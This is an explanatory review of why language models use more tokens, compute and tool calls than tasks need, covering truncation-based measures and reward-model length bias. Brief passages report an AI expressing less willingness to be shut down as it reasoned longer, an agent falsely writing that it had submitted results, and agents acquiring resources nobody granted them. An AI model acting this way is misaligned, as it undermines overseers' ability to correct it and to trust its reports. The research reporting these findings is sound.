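# When language models learn to use more compute, tokens and tool calls than a task needs

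## What it means for a model to use more than a task needs

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to write text itself, one token at a time. A token is roughly a short word or part of one, and the companies that sell access to models charge by the token. Two models can give the same correct answer at very different lengths. Suppose one uses 200 tokens and the other 5,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, lists a price of $40 per million tokens the model writes. At that price, the short answer costs $0.008 and the long one $0.20. The user who gets the long answer pays twenty-five times as much and waits longer for the same result.

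*CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares how two versions of one small model, trained differently, answered a children's word problem. Danny found 65 wrappers and 5 bottle caps at the park, and his collection now holds 31 bottle caps and 9 wrappers. The question was how many more wrappers than bottle caps he found. Both versions answered 60, but one did the subtraction once, while the other wrote five sections with headings, went back and forth over whether the 31 and the 9 mattered, and did the subtraction three times. In an example from *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), DeepSeek R1 wrote 619 tokens to add 1 and 2, when 17 would have been enough.

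Researchers call it overthinking when a model reasons for longer than a task needs. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) found that models of that generation tended to produce more separate solutions on easier maths problems than on harder ones. Newer models still do something similar. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), an average of 64.3% of six models' thinking tokens came after the study's reference point for stopping.

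### Tokens, reasoning traces and agents

Input tokens are everything the model reads, including the question, instructions, attached documents and the conversation so far. Output tokens are everything it writes. Output costs more because the model can process its input in parallel but must write one token after another. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens, and $1 per million input tokens that the provider has already processed and cached.

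Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer. This is text that works towards the answer, and the user may never see it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company hides the trace from developers but bills it as output. Its sample usage record has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, leaving 162 for the visible reply. That proportion is not unusual. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across the reasoning runs it analysed. Developers can usually choose an effort setting, from none to extra high, which influences how much the model reasons.

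A tool call is a request, written by the model in a fixed format, for other software to do something such as run a command or search the web. An agent is a model that acts over many turns by calling tools. The software around it is the harness, which Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines as the loop that repeatedly runs the model, carries out its tool calls and determines when the work is over. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also includes the operational configuration through which the model receives context and resumes work. Some tool calls have their own fee. OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches and also bills the returned text as tokens.

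Needless tokens can cost more in an agent because the model rereads its earlier output. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the harness appends tool calls and reasoning to the prompt and passes the whole prompt back to the model (InfoQ, 2026). Suppose an agent takes twenty turns and writes 5,000 needless tokens in the first. At Fable 5.2's prices, writing them costs $0.20. If the harness keeps them, the model reads them again in each of the remaining nineteen turns. Those 95,000 input tokens add $0.76 at the full input price, or about two cents from the cache. If the harness drops them, they cost nothing beyond the original $0.20.

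### How training reaches the length of an answer

A model begins by learning to predict text. Two later kinds of training have most to do with how long its answers run.

In preference training, people or a model acting as judge compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The scores reflect the judges' preferences, including ones nobody intended. One of these is length bias, a stronger preference for longer answers than their quality justifies.

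GRPO is a common method of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In Wu and Xie's account, it works roughly like this. The model writes a group of attempts at one question (sixteen in their experiments), and a program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. This is an outcome-only reward, so a correct answer of 200 tokens and a correct answer of 5,000 both score 1. If another thousand tokens of checking slightly raise the chance of being right, they also raise the expected reward, however much compute they use. A developer who wants the model to use fewer tokens or steps has to add a length penalty, an amount taken off the reward for each one.

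The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights. Training does not necessarily make reward a goal of the model, and showing what dispositions the model has learned requires separate evidence.

### What counts as excess

Excess consumption means the tokens, compute or tool calls that a model could leave out without making the result worse for the user. The result is whatever the user wanted, so worked steps are not excess if a student asked to see them. Whether a check is excess depends on how much it improves results over many similar tasks, rather than on whether it changed the answer once. Checking 65 − 5 a second time is pointless. Checking a forty-step proof a second time usually changes nothing, but it sometimes catches an error, so a model that never checked would be wrong more often.

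This is why "fewest tokens" is the wrong standard. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5.5 at five effort settings on 200 problems in maths, coding and science in *OckBench*. The last column here is calculated from their figures.

| Effort setting | Average output tokens | Correct | Points gained per extra 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 260 | 26.0% | |
| low | 1,603 | 75.0% | 36.5 |
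| medium | 4,692 | 86.0% | 3.6 |
| high | 10,018 | 88.5% | 0.5 |
| extra high | 13,271 | 90.0% | 0.5 |

The cheapest setting is wrong three times in four. The first thousand or so tokens of reasoning are an extraordinary bargain, and the last few thousand buy very little. (The top two steps rest on five and three extra correct answers, so the exact rates there mean little.)

Wu and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. For a question q and a budget of n tokens, the value of spending the budget is

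U(n) = Pr(correct | q, n) − λ·C(n)

where C(n) is the cost of n tokens and λ sets how heavily cost counts against accuracy. If C simply counts tokens, λ is the price per token: the amount of reward that one more token must earn to be worth spending. The model should continue while the next token raises the chance of a correct answer by more than λ, and stop once it does not. On an easy question the chance levels off almost at once, so the stopping point comes early. On a hard one it keeps climbing, and the same λ justifies a much longer trace.

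Whether extra tokens are worth their cost depends on how much the user values a correct answer. GPT-5.5 output costs $30 per million tokens, or three cents per thousand. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 to the user. Another thousand tokens must then add at least 3 percentage points to the chance of getting it. Medium effort just meets that threshold, and high effort falls far short. If the answer is worth $10, the threshold drops to 0.3 points and even extra high effort is worth its cost. Tokens that are worth buying at $10 but not at $1 still improve the result slightly, so they are not excess in the strict sense.

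How much a model gains from extra reasoning depends as much on the kind of task as on its difficulty. Wani and colleagues compared reasoning models with non-reasoning baselines on seven benchmarks, dividing the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the factor by which token use grew. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 scored 8.0 on a mathematics competition, where each step constrains the next, and 1.3 on MMLU-Pro, which they class as mostly recall. Reasoning can't reliably recover a fact the model never learned. At extra high effort, the two scores fell to 3.8 and 0.3. More effort occasionally lowered accuracy. Going from high to maximum effort lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy by 1.7 points on a set of 198 science questions, though that is only three or four questions, and the same change raised its accuracy by 2.4 points on a much larger and harder exam.

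In all of these cases, the model is still working on the task and will stop. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, distinguish such overthinking from what they call unbounded drift, where the output loops or keeps extending itself without moving toward an ending. Once a model is looping, another repetition isn't worth generating at any plausible price per token. Overthinking is harder to identify because each sentence looks like useful work.

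### Undiscouraged, learned and sought consumption

Someone who sees a model use 5,000 tokens on an easy question might conclude that nothing discouraged it from using so many, that training taught it to do so, or that it seeks resources. People easily confuse these claims, which require quite different evidence.

Undiscouraged consumption is the mildest claim, meaning only that the model gained nothing by stopping early. Much of the evidence can come from checking whether the reward penalizes consumption. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) reason this way to argue that outcome-only rewards give a model no reason to stop. An experiment can test the claim by adding a small penalty per token and changing nothing else. If the traces shrink and accuracy holds, the lack of a penalty was enough to let the excess persist. That result does not show where the long traces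 came from, because a penalty can also reduce a habit that training had built.

Learned consumption means that training rewarded length and the model came to produce it as a result. To show this, one could train two copies of a model from the same starting point, changing only whether the reward favours length, and compare them on tasks where length does not help. A test that takes less compute is to pad existing answers without adding content and check whether the reward model scores them higher. A model may also learn to reason at length because doing so helps on hard problems, then carry the habit over to easy ones. The habit is still learned, but the reward did not favour padding, so checking the reward model for that bias would not reveal the cause.

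Consumption is sought when the model pursues compute, money or access as a goal. Long answers are almost worthless as evidence of this, because a model that rambles uses tokens but acquires nothing. The relevant evidence is resource-seeking, which means acquiring resources beyond what anyone granted. One instance would not settle much, and an investigator would first have to rule out other explanations, such as vague permissions, a harness that retries without limit, or hostile text in something the agent read. Even then, the agent may have sought the resource only for the sake of the task, as when it rents an extra server to finish a job. The stronger claim, that an agent values resources for themselves, would require evidence that it keeps acquiring them across varied tasks when they no longer help, or gives up success on a task to get them. In a few reported incidents, agents took resources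 nobody had given them, and each incident has to meet these tests before it supports any claim about goals.

### Why it goes unnoticed, and who pays

The long and short answers in the opening example are both correct, so a test that records only accuracy scores them the same. Most tests have been of this kind. Du and colleagues point out that well-known benchmarks measure output quality but not token use, and that those based on people's preferences can even reward verbosity. In their own test, which also counted tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Flash at maximum effort got 82.5% of the problems right and GPT-5.4 at medium effort got 82.0%, but DeepSeek averaged 83,585 tokens per problem, about 26 times GPT-5.4's 3,177. They had picked problems on which models' token use varied widely, so the gap on everyday work is probably smaller. DeepSeek's run still cost less, $4.70 against $9.50 for GPT-5.4, because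 its tokens are much cheaper.

When the provider hides the reasoning trace, a user who receives a 162-token reply cannot tell from it whether the model used a thousand tokens of reasoning or twenty thousand. Only the usage record gives the count, and users cannot tell from the count alone how much of the reasoning was necessary.

Users who pay by the token are charged for the surplus and wait longer for answers. When users pay a fixed subscription, the provider absorbs most of the expense. In both cases the provider's machines serve fewer requests per hour, so other users who share the hardware may have to queue. Zhang and colleagues focus on attacks that deliberately inflate consumption, but they also describe a case without an attacker. When DeepSeek-R1 launched, heavy traffic and the underestimated compute demands of its long reasoning saturated the available capacity and disrupted the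 service.

Owning the hardware changes the price of wasted tokens more than the number wasted. Wani and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on their own eight-chip server for about $0.14 per million tokens, compared with $3.60 from a cloud provider. The $0.14 figure assumes enough work to keep the server busy, and on a busy server needless tokens delay useful ones.

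## Measuring how much of an answer's reasoning was unnecessary

If a model's reasoning trace is visible, a researcher can estimate how much of it the model needed by cutting the trace short and checking whether the model still answers correctly. Zhai and colleagues used this idea to define the redundancy ratio, which is the share of a correct trace that can be cut from the end while the model still gives the right answer.

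### The truncation procedure

1. Give the model a problem with a known answer, and keep the trace only if the final answer is right.
2. Split the trace into N steps. Zhai and colleagues cut at blank lines and before sentences that open with words like "So", "Wait" or "Alternatively", then merged any piece shorter than twelve words into the one before it.
3. Keep the first k steps, add the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning, and prompt for a final answer. The model must now answer from what it has written so far.
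4. Repeat for different values of k. The smallest k that produces the right answer is k*.
5. Compute the redundancy ratio, 1 − k*/N.

Suppose a trace has 40 steps. The forced answer is wrong after each of the first seven and right after the eighth, so k* = 8 and the ratio is 1 − 8/40, or 80%. Later changes in the forced answer don't affect the ratio, so it would still be 80% if the answer became wrong again at step 15 and right again at step 25.

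Steps differ in length, so 80% of the steps may not contain 80% of the tokens. Zhai and colleagues also computed the ratio by words, and the two versions never differed by more than about five percentage points. They set the minimum step length at 12 words, and varying it between 6 and 24 changed DeepSeek-R1's ratio by less than a point. However, the ratio in this check was about 76%, while their main result for the same set of problems is 69%.

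### Four models on school and competition maths

Zhai and colleagues tested four models from 2025: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained to imitate R1's traces. Each model tried 60 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500, which are graded from Level 1 to Level 5. The models tried each problem three times, producing 2,520 traces. Zhai and colleagues measured the 1,880 traces that ended in a correct answer.

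For the figures in brackets, the researchers gave the same partial traces to GPT-4o mini, a separate model that does not write a reasoning trace, and asked it for the answer.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MATH-500, Level 1 | MATH-500, Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% (58.1%) | 69.0% (58.2%) | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% (59.7%) | 91.0% (60.2%) | 94.7% | 84.7% |
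| R1-Distill-7B | 67.5% (34.1%) | 61.3% (52.0%) | 73.1% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% (33.5%) | 90.9% (31.0%) | 93.9% | 82.6% |

In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median k* was 1, so at least half of the correct traces could have stopped after their first step. In one MATH-500 problem, log x² is defined for x < a or x > b, and the task is to find a + b. R1's first step worked out that x only has to be non-zero, which gives a = b = 0. R1 then wrote 85 more steps, rederiving this in about a dozen ways and considering whether "log" meant base 10. At the other extreme, a base-conversion problem took 45 steps, all of them necessary.

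The outside judge's figures are lower everywhere, by almost 60 points for Qwen3. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting an answer from its own style of trace. It may also be working out the answer from the problem, with little help from the trace. Qwen3's own figure is the relevant one for estimating how much it could have left unwritten, because Qwen3 will be giving the answer. The judge's figure is a better guide to how soon the written reasoning is enough for another reader.

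The ratio was 10 to 27 points lower on the hardest problems (Level 5) than on the easiest (Level 1). R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps on the easiest problems and 19 on the hardest, but its traces also grew longer, so on average more than half of a trace was still redundant.

The researchers also sorted each model's 450 attempts at MATH-500, right and wrong, into ten equal groups by length. R1 got 93.3% right in its third and fourth shortest groups and 44.4% in its longest. R1-Distill-7B dropped from 91.1% to 24.4%, QwQ from 93.3% to 73.3%, and Qwen3 from 100% to 84.4%. It would be a mistake to read this as length causing errors. Hard problems produce long traces and wrong answers, so the drop would appear even if length did no harm. The researchers also set a cap of 8,192 tokens, and a trace that hit the cap before reaching an answer would count as wrong. (The cap can't have applied to everything,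 since Qwen3's longest group averages 8,898 words.)

### Why a ratio of 90% does not mean a saving of 90%

Finding k* requires the answer key. The researcher can see that the forced answer at step 8 was right, but the model did not have the key when it wrote step 9, so checking may have been reasonable. Zhai and colleagues accept this and say that the ratio measures whether the model still needs a step to reach the answer, which is a separate question from whether the step was worth writing.

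Removing a model's checks indiscriminately can lower its accuracy. In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) blocked Qwen3-32B from writing 17 words that tend to open another round of checking, such as "wait", "hmm" and "however". On AIME 2025, a 30-problem American school competition, the model used 23% fewer thinking tokens, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, from 72%. Some of the text those words introduce is evidently useful.

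Zhai and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they stopped R1's reasoning as soon as two steps in a row ended with the same number. This cut the word count by 68% but lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because R1 often restates an intermediate quantity just before the final calculation.

A model may also be able to answer an easy problem without reasoning. Its k* will then be 1 whatever the trace contains. Because the procedure starts at step 1, it can't distinguish a useful first step from one that made no difference. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* tested six open models of the same generation without reasoning. They averaged 69% on MATH-500, compared with 95% with full reasoning. So reasoning was not needed for a right answer on about two-thirds of attempts, but removing it would lower accuracy by about 26 points. The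 redundancy ratio leaves out this loss because it counts only traces that ended in a correct answer.

Deleting steps one at a time makes traces look even more wasteful. When Zhai and colleagues removed single steps from MATH-500 traces, the answer changed in only 80 of 8,507 cases. But if a trace states a crucial result three times, the model can do without any one of those statements but not all three, so these results can't be added up to estimate how much of a trace could be cut.

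### Sampling several answers at each stop

A single forced answer can be right by luck, and trying more stopping points makes a lucky answer more likely. Step-wise truncation probing, which *Constructing Pareto Frontiers* introduced in October 2026, reduces this problem by sampling 16 answers at each stopping point, including one before any reasoning. The reference point is the earliest stopping point at which the share of right answers is highest. The overthinking ratio is the share of thinking tokens written after the reference point. Accuracy degradation is how far the share of right answers falls between the reference point and the end of the trace.

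Suppose the steps in the earlier 40-step trace are equally long, and 10 of the 16 answers are right at step 8, 15 at step 20 and 14 at the end. A single try at step 8 would probably succeed, giving a redundancy ratio of 80%. Probing instead puts the reference point at step 20, so the overthinking ratio is 50% and the accuracy degradation is one answer in 16, or about 6 percentage points.

The study covered 963 questions and sampled 16 traces per question from each model. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

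| Benchmark | Right with no reasoning | Right with full reasoning | Thinking tokens after the reference point | Accuracy lost by the end (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 |

More surplus reasoning does not always mean a greater loss of accuracy. MATH-500 has the most surplus reasoning and the smallest loss, while GPQA-Diamond has less surplus reasoning but a loss of 17 points. After the early part of a trace, most steps neither raised nor lowered accuracy measurably.

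These numbers are probably too high. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, and with few samples an early stopping point can get a perfect score by chance. The average overthinking ratio was 74.7% with four answers per stopping point, 69.1% with eight and 64.3% with all sixteen. It was still falling at sixteen, so more sampling would probably lower it further. The average loss of accuracy also fell, from 11.1 to 9.0 points.

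The definition also counts the whole trace as overthinking when a model never gets a problem right. Every stopping point then scores zero, so the earliest one, before any reasoning, counts as the best. The reasoning tokens did not improve the score, but the model was not continuing to reason after it had found the answer.

Probing also leaves more room for the answer than Zhai and colleagues' method. They allowed 64 tokens, while the probing study allowed 4,096, which is enough to work through many problems in the answer itself. The overthinking ratio counts only thinking tokens, so it looks like a saving when the model moves reasoning from its thinking to its answer.

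Both methods need more than one trace per question, because the overthinking ratios of two traces by the same model on the same question differed by 20 points on average.

### Verbose and harmful overthinking

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) names two outcomes that can follow when a model keeps reasoning after reaching the right answer. In verbose overthinking, the final answer is still right, while in harmful overthinking, the model abandons the right answer. A redundancy ratio calculated only on traces that end with the right answer misses every case of harmful overthinking.

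Researchers forced an answer after every step of a trace, as in truncation, but included traces whose final answer was wrong. Qwen3's final answer was right in 55.8% of traces on GPQA and 58.3% on AIME 2025. In another 22.1% and 33.3% of traces, respectively, it reached the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. For a second model, InternS1, this happened in 20.3% of traces on GPQA and 33.3% on AIME 2025. Stopping every trace at its first right answer would raise Qwen3's GPQA score to 77.9%, but this is impossible in practice because it requires the answer key.

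Some of those early right answers may have been luck. GPQA questions have four options and Qwen3 averaged about 125 steps on them, so a model that keeps changing its answer will sometimes land on the right option by chance. This probably inflates the GPQA figure. Luck is a poor explanation for the AIME result, because AIME answers are whole numbers between 0 and 999, although an exam of 30 problems gives only a rough rate. Caldarella and colleagues also found more harmful overthinking on free-form questions with images (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). Guessing would produce the opposite pattern if the questions were otherwise alike.

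In one example, a model is working out how a food chain would change if the gulls disappeared. It correctly answers that krill would decrease, then changes its answer to herring, even though its own explanation has herring increasing. An AI judge sorted 4,842 harmful traces from image-and-text models by type of mistake. Most involved faulty logic of this sort or a misreading of the image, and arithmetic errors were much rarer.

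Shorter traces are not necessarily safer. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped models once the answer had stayed the same for five steps, the average trace shrank from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Some of the models would have corrected a mistake if allowed to continue.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Testing whether length itself does harm requires varying it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions designed to be easy and distracting. In one, you have an apple and an orange, a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange, and you are asked how many fruits you have. The answer is two, and models that barely reasoned almost always got questions like this right.

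The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they told the model how much to reason. In the natural version, they had it answer each question five times and ranked the answers by length. In both versions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the question contained five distractions, but only in the natural version.

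A reader of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* on the forum LessWrong objected that confusion could cause both the length and the errors, since a model that gets stuck on a question writes more and is also more likely to be wrong. This is a good objection to the natural version, and it may explain R1's collapse. It is much weaker against the controlled version, which compares average accuracy across budgets that the researchers chose. Opus 4's smaller decline is therefore better evidence that longer reasoning did harm. The two versions gave different results on logic puzzles, where a larger requested budget helped some models but naturally longer answers were less accurate for most.

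The effect depends heavily on the task. Gema and colleagues found that models stayed accurate at greater lengths on standard arithmetic benchmarks. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) ranked answers by length in the same way and found that longer answers did worse on every benchmark when the prompt contained misleading material. Without that material, longer answers did worse on two benchmarks and better on two others. The study used natural lengths, so the objection about confusion also applies to it.

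Gema and colleagues also asked models about being shut down. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its responses expressing willingness to be shut down fell from 60% to 47%, while most other models barely changed. The models were only answering questions, and none tried to acquire anything or keep itself running.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled length more strictly by adding "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early and cutting it off at a set budget. On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 rose from 37.8% at 2,000 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The rise is clear, but the fall amounts to about half a problem, which is weak evidence of harm. Their counts of answers that changed from right to wrong suggest much greater harm, but they don't fit the accuracy figures, because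 they imply a net loss of 55 correct answers beyond 12,000 tokens on a set of 60 problems. A more useful result is that the best budget was about 1,500 tokens for easy MATH-500 problems and about 8,000 for the hardest.

### Newer models

Truncation requires the full reasoning trace and a way to restart the model partway through it. Anyone can do this with an open model, but outsiders generally can't with the strongest commercial models of 2026 because the providers hide the traces. As a result, there are fewer direct measurements of redundancy for the models that most people pay for.

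Luo and Chen's work is the closest thing to an update. They measured how much of the reasoning trace came after the correct answer first appeared. In correct runs of Qwen3-32B, also a 2025 model, this share was between 32% and 69%, depending on the benchmark. They also tested IBM's Granite-4.2, from 2026. Using a small model to steer it away from repeated checking, they removed 40% of its thinking tokens on two maths competitions without losing accuracy, so at least that much of its reasoning on those problems was unnecessary.

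For closed models, researchers can change the effort setting and compare the scores. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that GPT-6 Astra reasons more briefly than the other 2026 models they compared, and that turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on competition maths from 25.0% to 97.5%. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests judgement in long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.2% at low effort, 55.6% at extra high and 56.0% at maximum, so reasoning beyond the low setting did not improve its score on those tasks.

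*SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that run scientific experiments, found that more reasoning let the Claude 5.5 models correct a mistake they otherwise made, but three other models showed no detectable gain from their highest reasoning settings. Long reasoning also stopped some runs from finishing. In 33 of 198 runs, Claude Opus at maximum effort used up its input-token budget because it had to reread its earlier reasoning at every turn. It never submitted a result in those runs, although in 16 of them it wrote that it had.

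### Choosing a measure

The redundancy ratio suits a developer comparing two versions of an open model, for example before and after adding a length penalty. It requires one short answer at each stopping point, and many of its biases will be similar for both versions. The developer should use the same problems each time and publish the ratio alongside accuracy over all attempts and accuracy with no reasoning. Otherwise, a version that gives up on hard problems could look like an improvement.

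Step-wise probing is better for working out how much accuracy an earlier stop would gain or lose, but it requires many sampled answers. A 40-step trace has 41 stopping points and takes 656 samples, or 16 per stopping point. Someone mainly worried about wrong answers should measure the rate of harmful overthinking on all traces, preferably on questions where a guess is unlikely to be right.

A customer deciding what to pay for can skip these measures and run the same tasks at several effort settings, recording accuracy and total tokens at each. This works on closed models because it doesn't require access to the trace. It also compares settings the customer can choose, whereas finding the stopping point k* requires the answer key.

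## How training rewards can favour longer output

Training can lengthen a model's output even if nobody asks for length. A reward model may score long answers higher than they deserve. A reward that depends only on the final answer may let the model keep trying without penalty. The formula that turns rewards into weight updates may also treat long and short answers differently.

### From a slight preference to a strong one

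Developers usually train a reward model on the assumption that the chance of a judge picking answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose two answers are equally good, but judges pick the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model matches this rate by scoring the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher.

The developer then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from its starting point. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard solution, in which the ideal trained model writes each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(R/β), where R is the answer's score. If the starting model wrote the long and short answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of the long answer become 1.5^10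 to 1, or about 58 to 1. The ideal model would then write the long answer 98% of the time, although judges only slightly preferred it. The 98% is only an illustration, because real training may stop well before this ideal and the effect depends on the scale of the scores.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain the bias towards longer output as compression followed by amplification. Human raters weigh many things at once, and the reward model has to reduce them to one number. Features that are easy to detect, such as length and formatting, survive this compression better than truthfulness does. If AI judges replace the human raters, the reward model learns the AI judges' biases instead.

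### The early demonstration

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed that training rewards can strongly favour longer output. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which had already learned from example answers, on three sets of preferences. WebGPT has human ratings of long answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical forum answers. RLCD has conversations in which a model wrote the better reply when prompted to be helpful and the worse one when prompted to be unhelpful.

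| Preference data | Pairs where the longer answer won | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before and after training | Reward gain not explained by length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

For the last column, the researchers sorted answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. If training had improved answers of a given length, the reward within that band would have risen. On WebGPT, rewards within bands barely rose, and almost all of the overall gain came from answers getting longer.

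The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. The figure was 15% in a run with a stronger penalty for drift, which kept the lengths closer together. On Stack, the starting answers were already near the length limit, so the model could gain less by lengthening them.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges standing in for human raters preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the reward model was used. The length formula achieved 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for the reward model.

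The AI judges may also have favoured longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result. The longest of every eight answers from the starting WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The model trained on the length formula won 56% of the time with answers averaging only 118 tokens, so training for length had apparently changed the content of the answers too.

The WebGPT data had the weakest preference for longer answers, but the reward model trained on it had the strongest correlation between length and score. That model scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally. Where the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually scored higher, whether or not the data marked it as the better one. Balancing the lengths in the training data did not reliably remove the correlation. On RLCD, for example, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

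### Reward models and judges since then

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found a similar bias in reward models built on newer language models. One built on Qwen2.5-7B matched the human label on 81% of pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. For one built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 81% and 48%, the second slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

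Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a biased reward model teaches a language model to write at length. They had different reward models relabel the same 8,000 pairs of answers, then trained a copy of Qwen on each set of labels. The copy trained on the ordinary reward model's labels averaged 254 tokens per answer, while the copy trained on labels from a reward model corrected for length bias averaged 174. GPT-4 preferred the longer-writing copy to the starting model 62% of the time, and the shorter-writing copy 67% of the time. The extra 80 tokens evidently did not improve the answers by this measure, which is good evidence that models can learn to write more than a task needs, at least for small models and ordinary chat.

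GPT-4, the judge, also tended to rate longer answers higher, so the benchmark reports a second win rate that adjusts statistically for this tendency. In the four comparisons that used ordinary reward models, the adjustment lowered the win rate by 2.5 to 5.6 points. It may have removed some credit that longer answers deserved for useful detail.

The bias also depends on how long the answers already are. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to their reward model's scores and found that the reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places dipped slightly.

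That may be why *PIKA* (2025) found only a mild effect among answers of around 1,300 tokens. Across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each, the chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The reward model chose the longest candidate for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The correlation between reward and length was 0.31.

Lamparth and colleagues found an average correlation of almost the same size, 0.32, across five reward models, ignoring whether each was positive or negative. These newer figures pool answers to different questions, some of which need longer answers than others, whereas Singhal and colleagues' 0.72 comes from comparing answers to the same question. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that the bias has halved. The same-question comparison is the one that matters when a model learns which of its attempts to repeat,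 and its results can differ greatly from pooled ones. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that cut the pooled correlation to 0.04. Among answers to the same question, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

### When the longer answer really is better

Longer answers are often better, so a correlation with length does not prove bias. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to rate a thorough explanation above a vague one, and that users sometimes ask for detail.

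Longer replies can also be more candid. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posts whose authors had behaved badly, according to other users. Replies that took the author's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after the researchers adjusted for the model and the prompt. Presumably it takes more words to explain to someone that they were wrong. A reward model that favoured long replies to these posts would partly be rewarding candour.

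Singhal and colleagues compared outputs within bands of similar length to see whether anything besides length had improved. This comparison can't show whether the added length was useful, because that requires holding quality fixed and varying the length.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for length bias on grade-school maths problems. For each problem, a small model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and a wrong one (184 words), then rewrote the correct solution at greater length (477 words). Each reward model compared the wrong solution with both versions of the correct one. A reward model without length bias should pick the correct solution equally often with either version.

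All five reward models showed some length bias, though not always in the same direction. An older one, released in 2023, favoured longer text. It usually chose the correct solution when that solution was wordy, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models favoured shorter text and were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the right one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

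One weakness is that the small model may have added errors or clumsy phrasing when it stretched a solution to almost three times its length, and those could justify a lower score from a reward model. Still, a developer in 2026 can't assume that a reward model favours long answers, or that one built not to favour them is neutral about length.

### Wordiness under uncertainty

Models also tend to write more when they are less sure of the answer. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) asked 14 models for the shortest possible answers to questions whose correct answers were at most three tokens long, so almost anything longer was padding. The most concise model, Llama-3-70B, still went over three tokens 14% of the time, and Mistral-7B did so 74% of the time.

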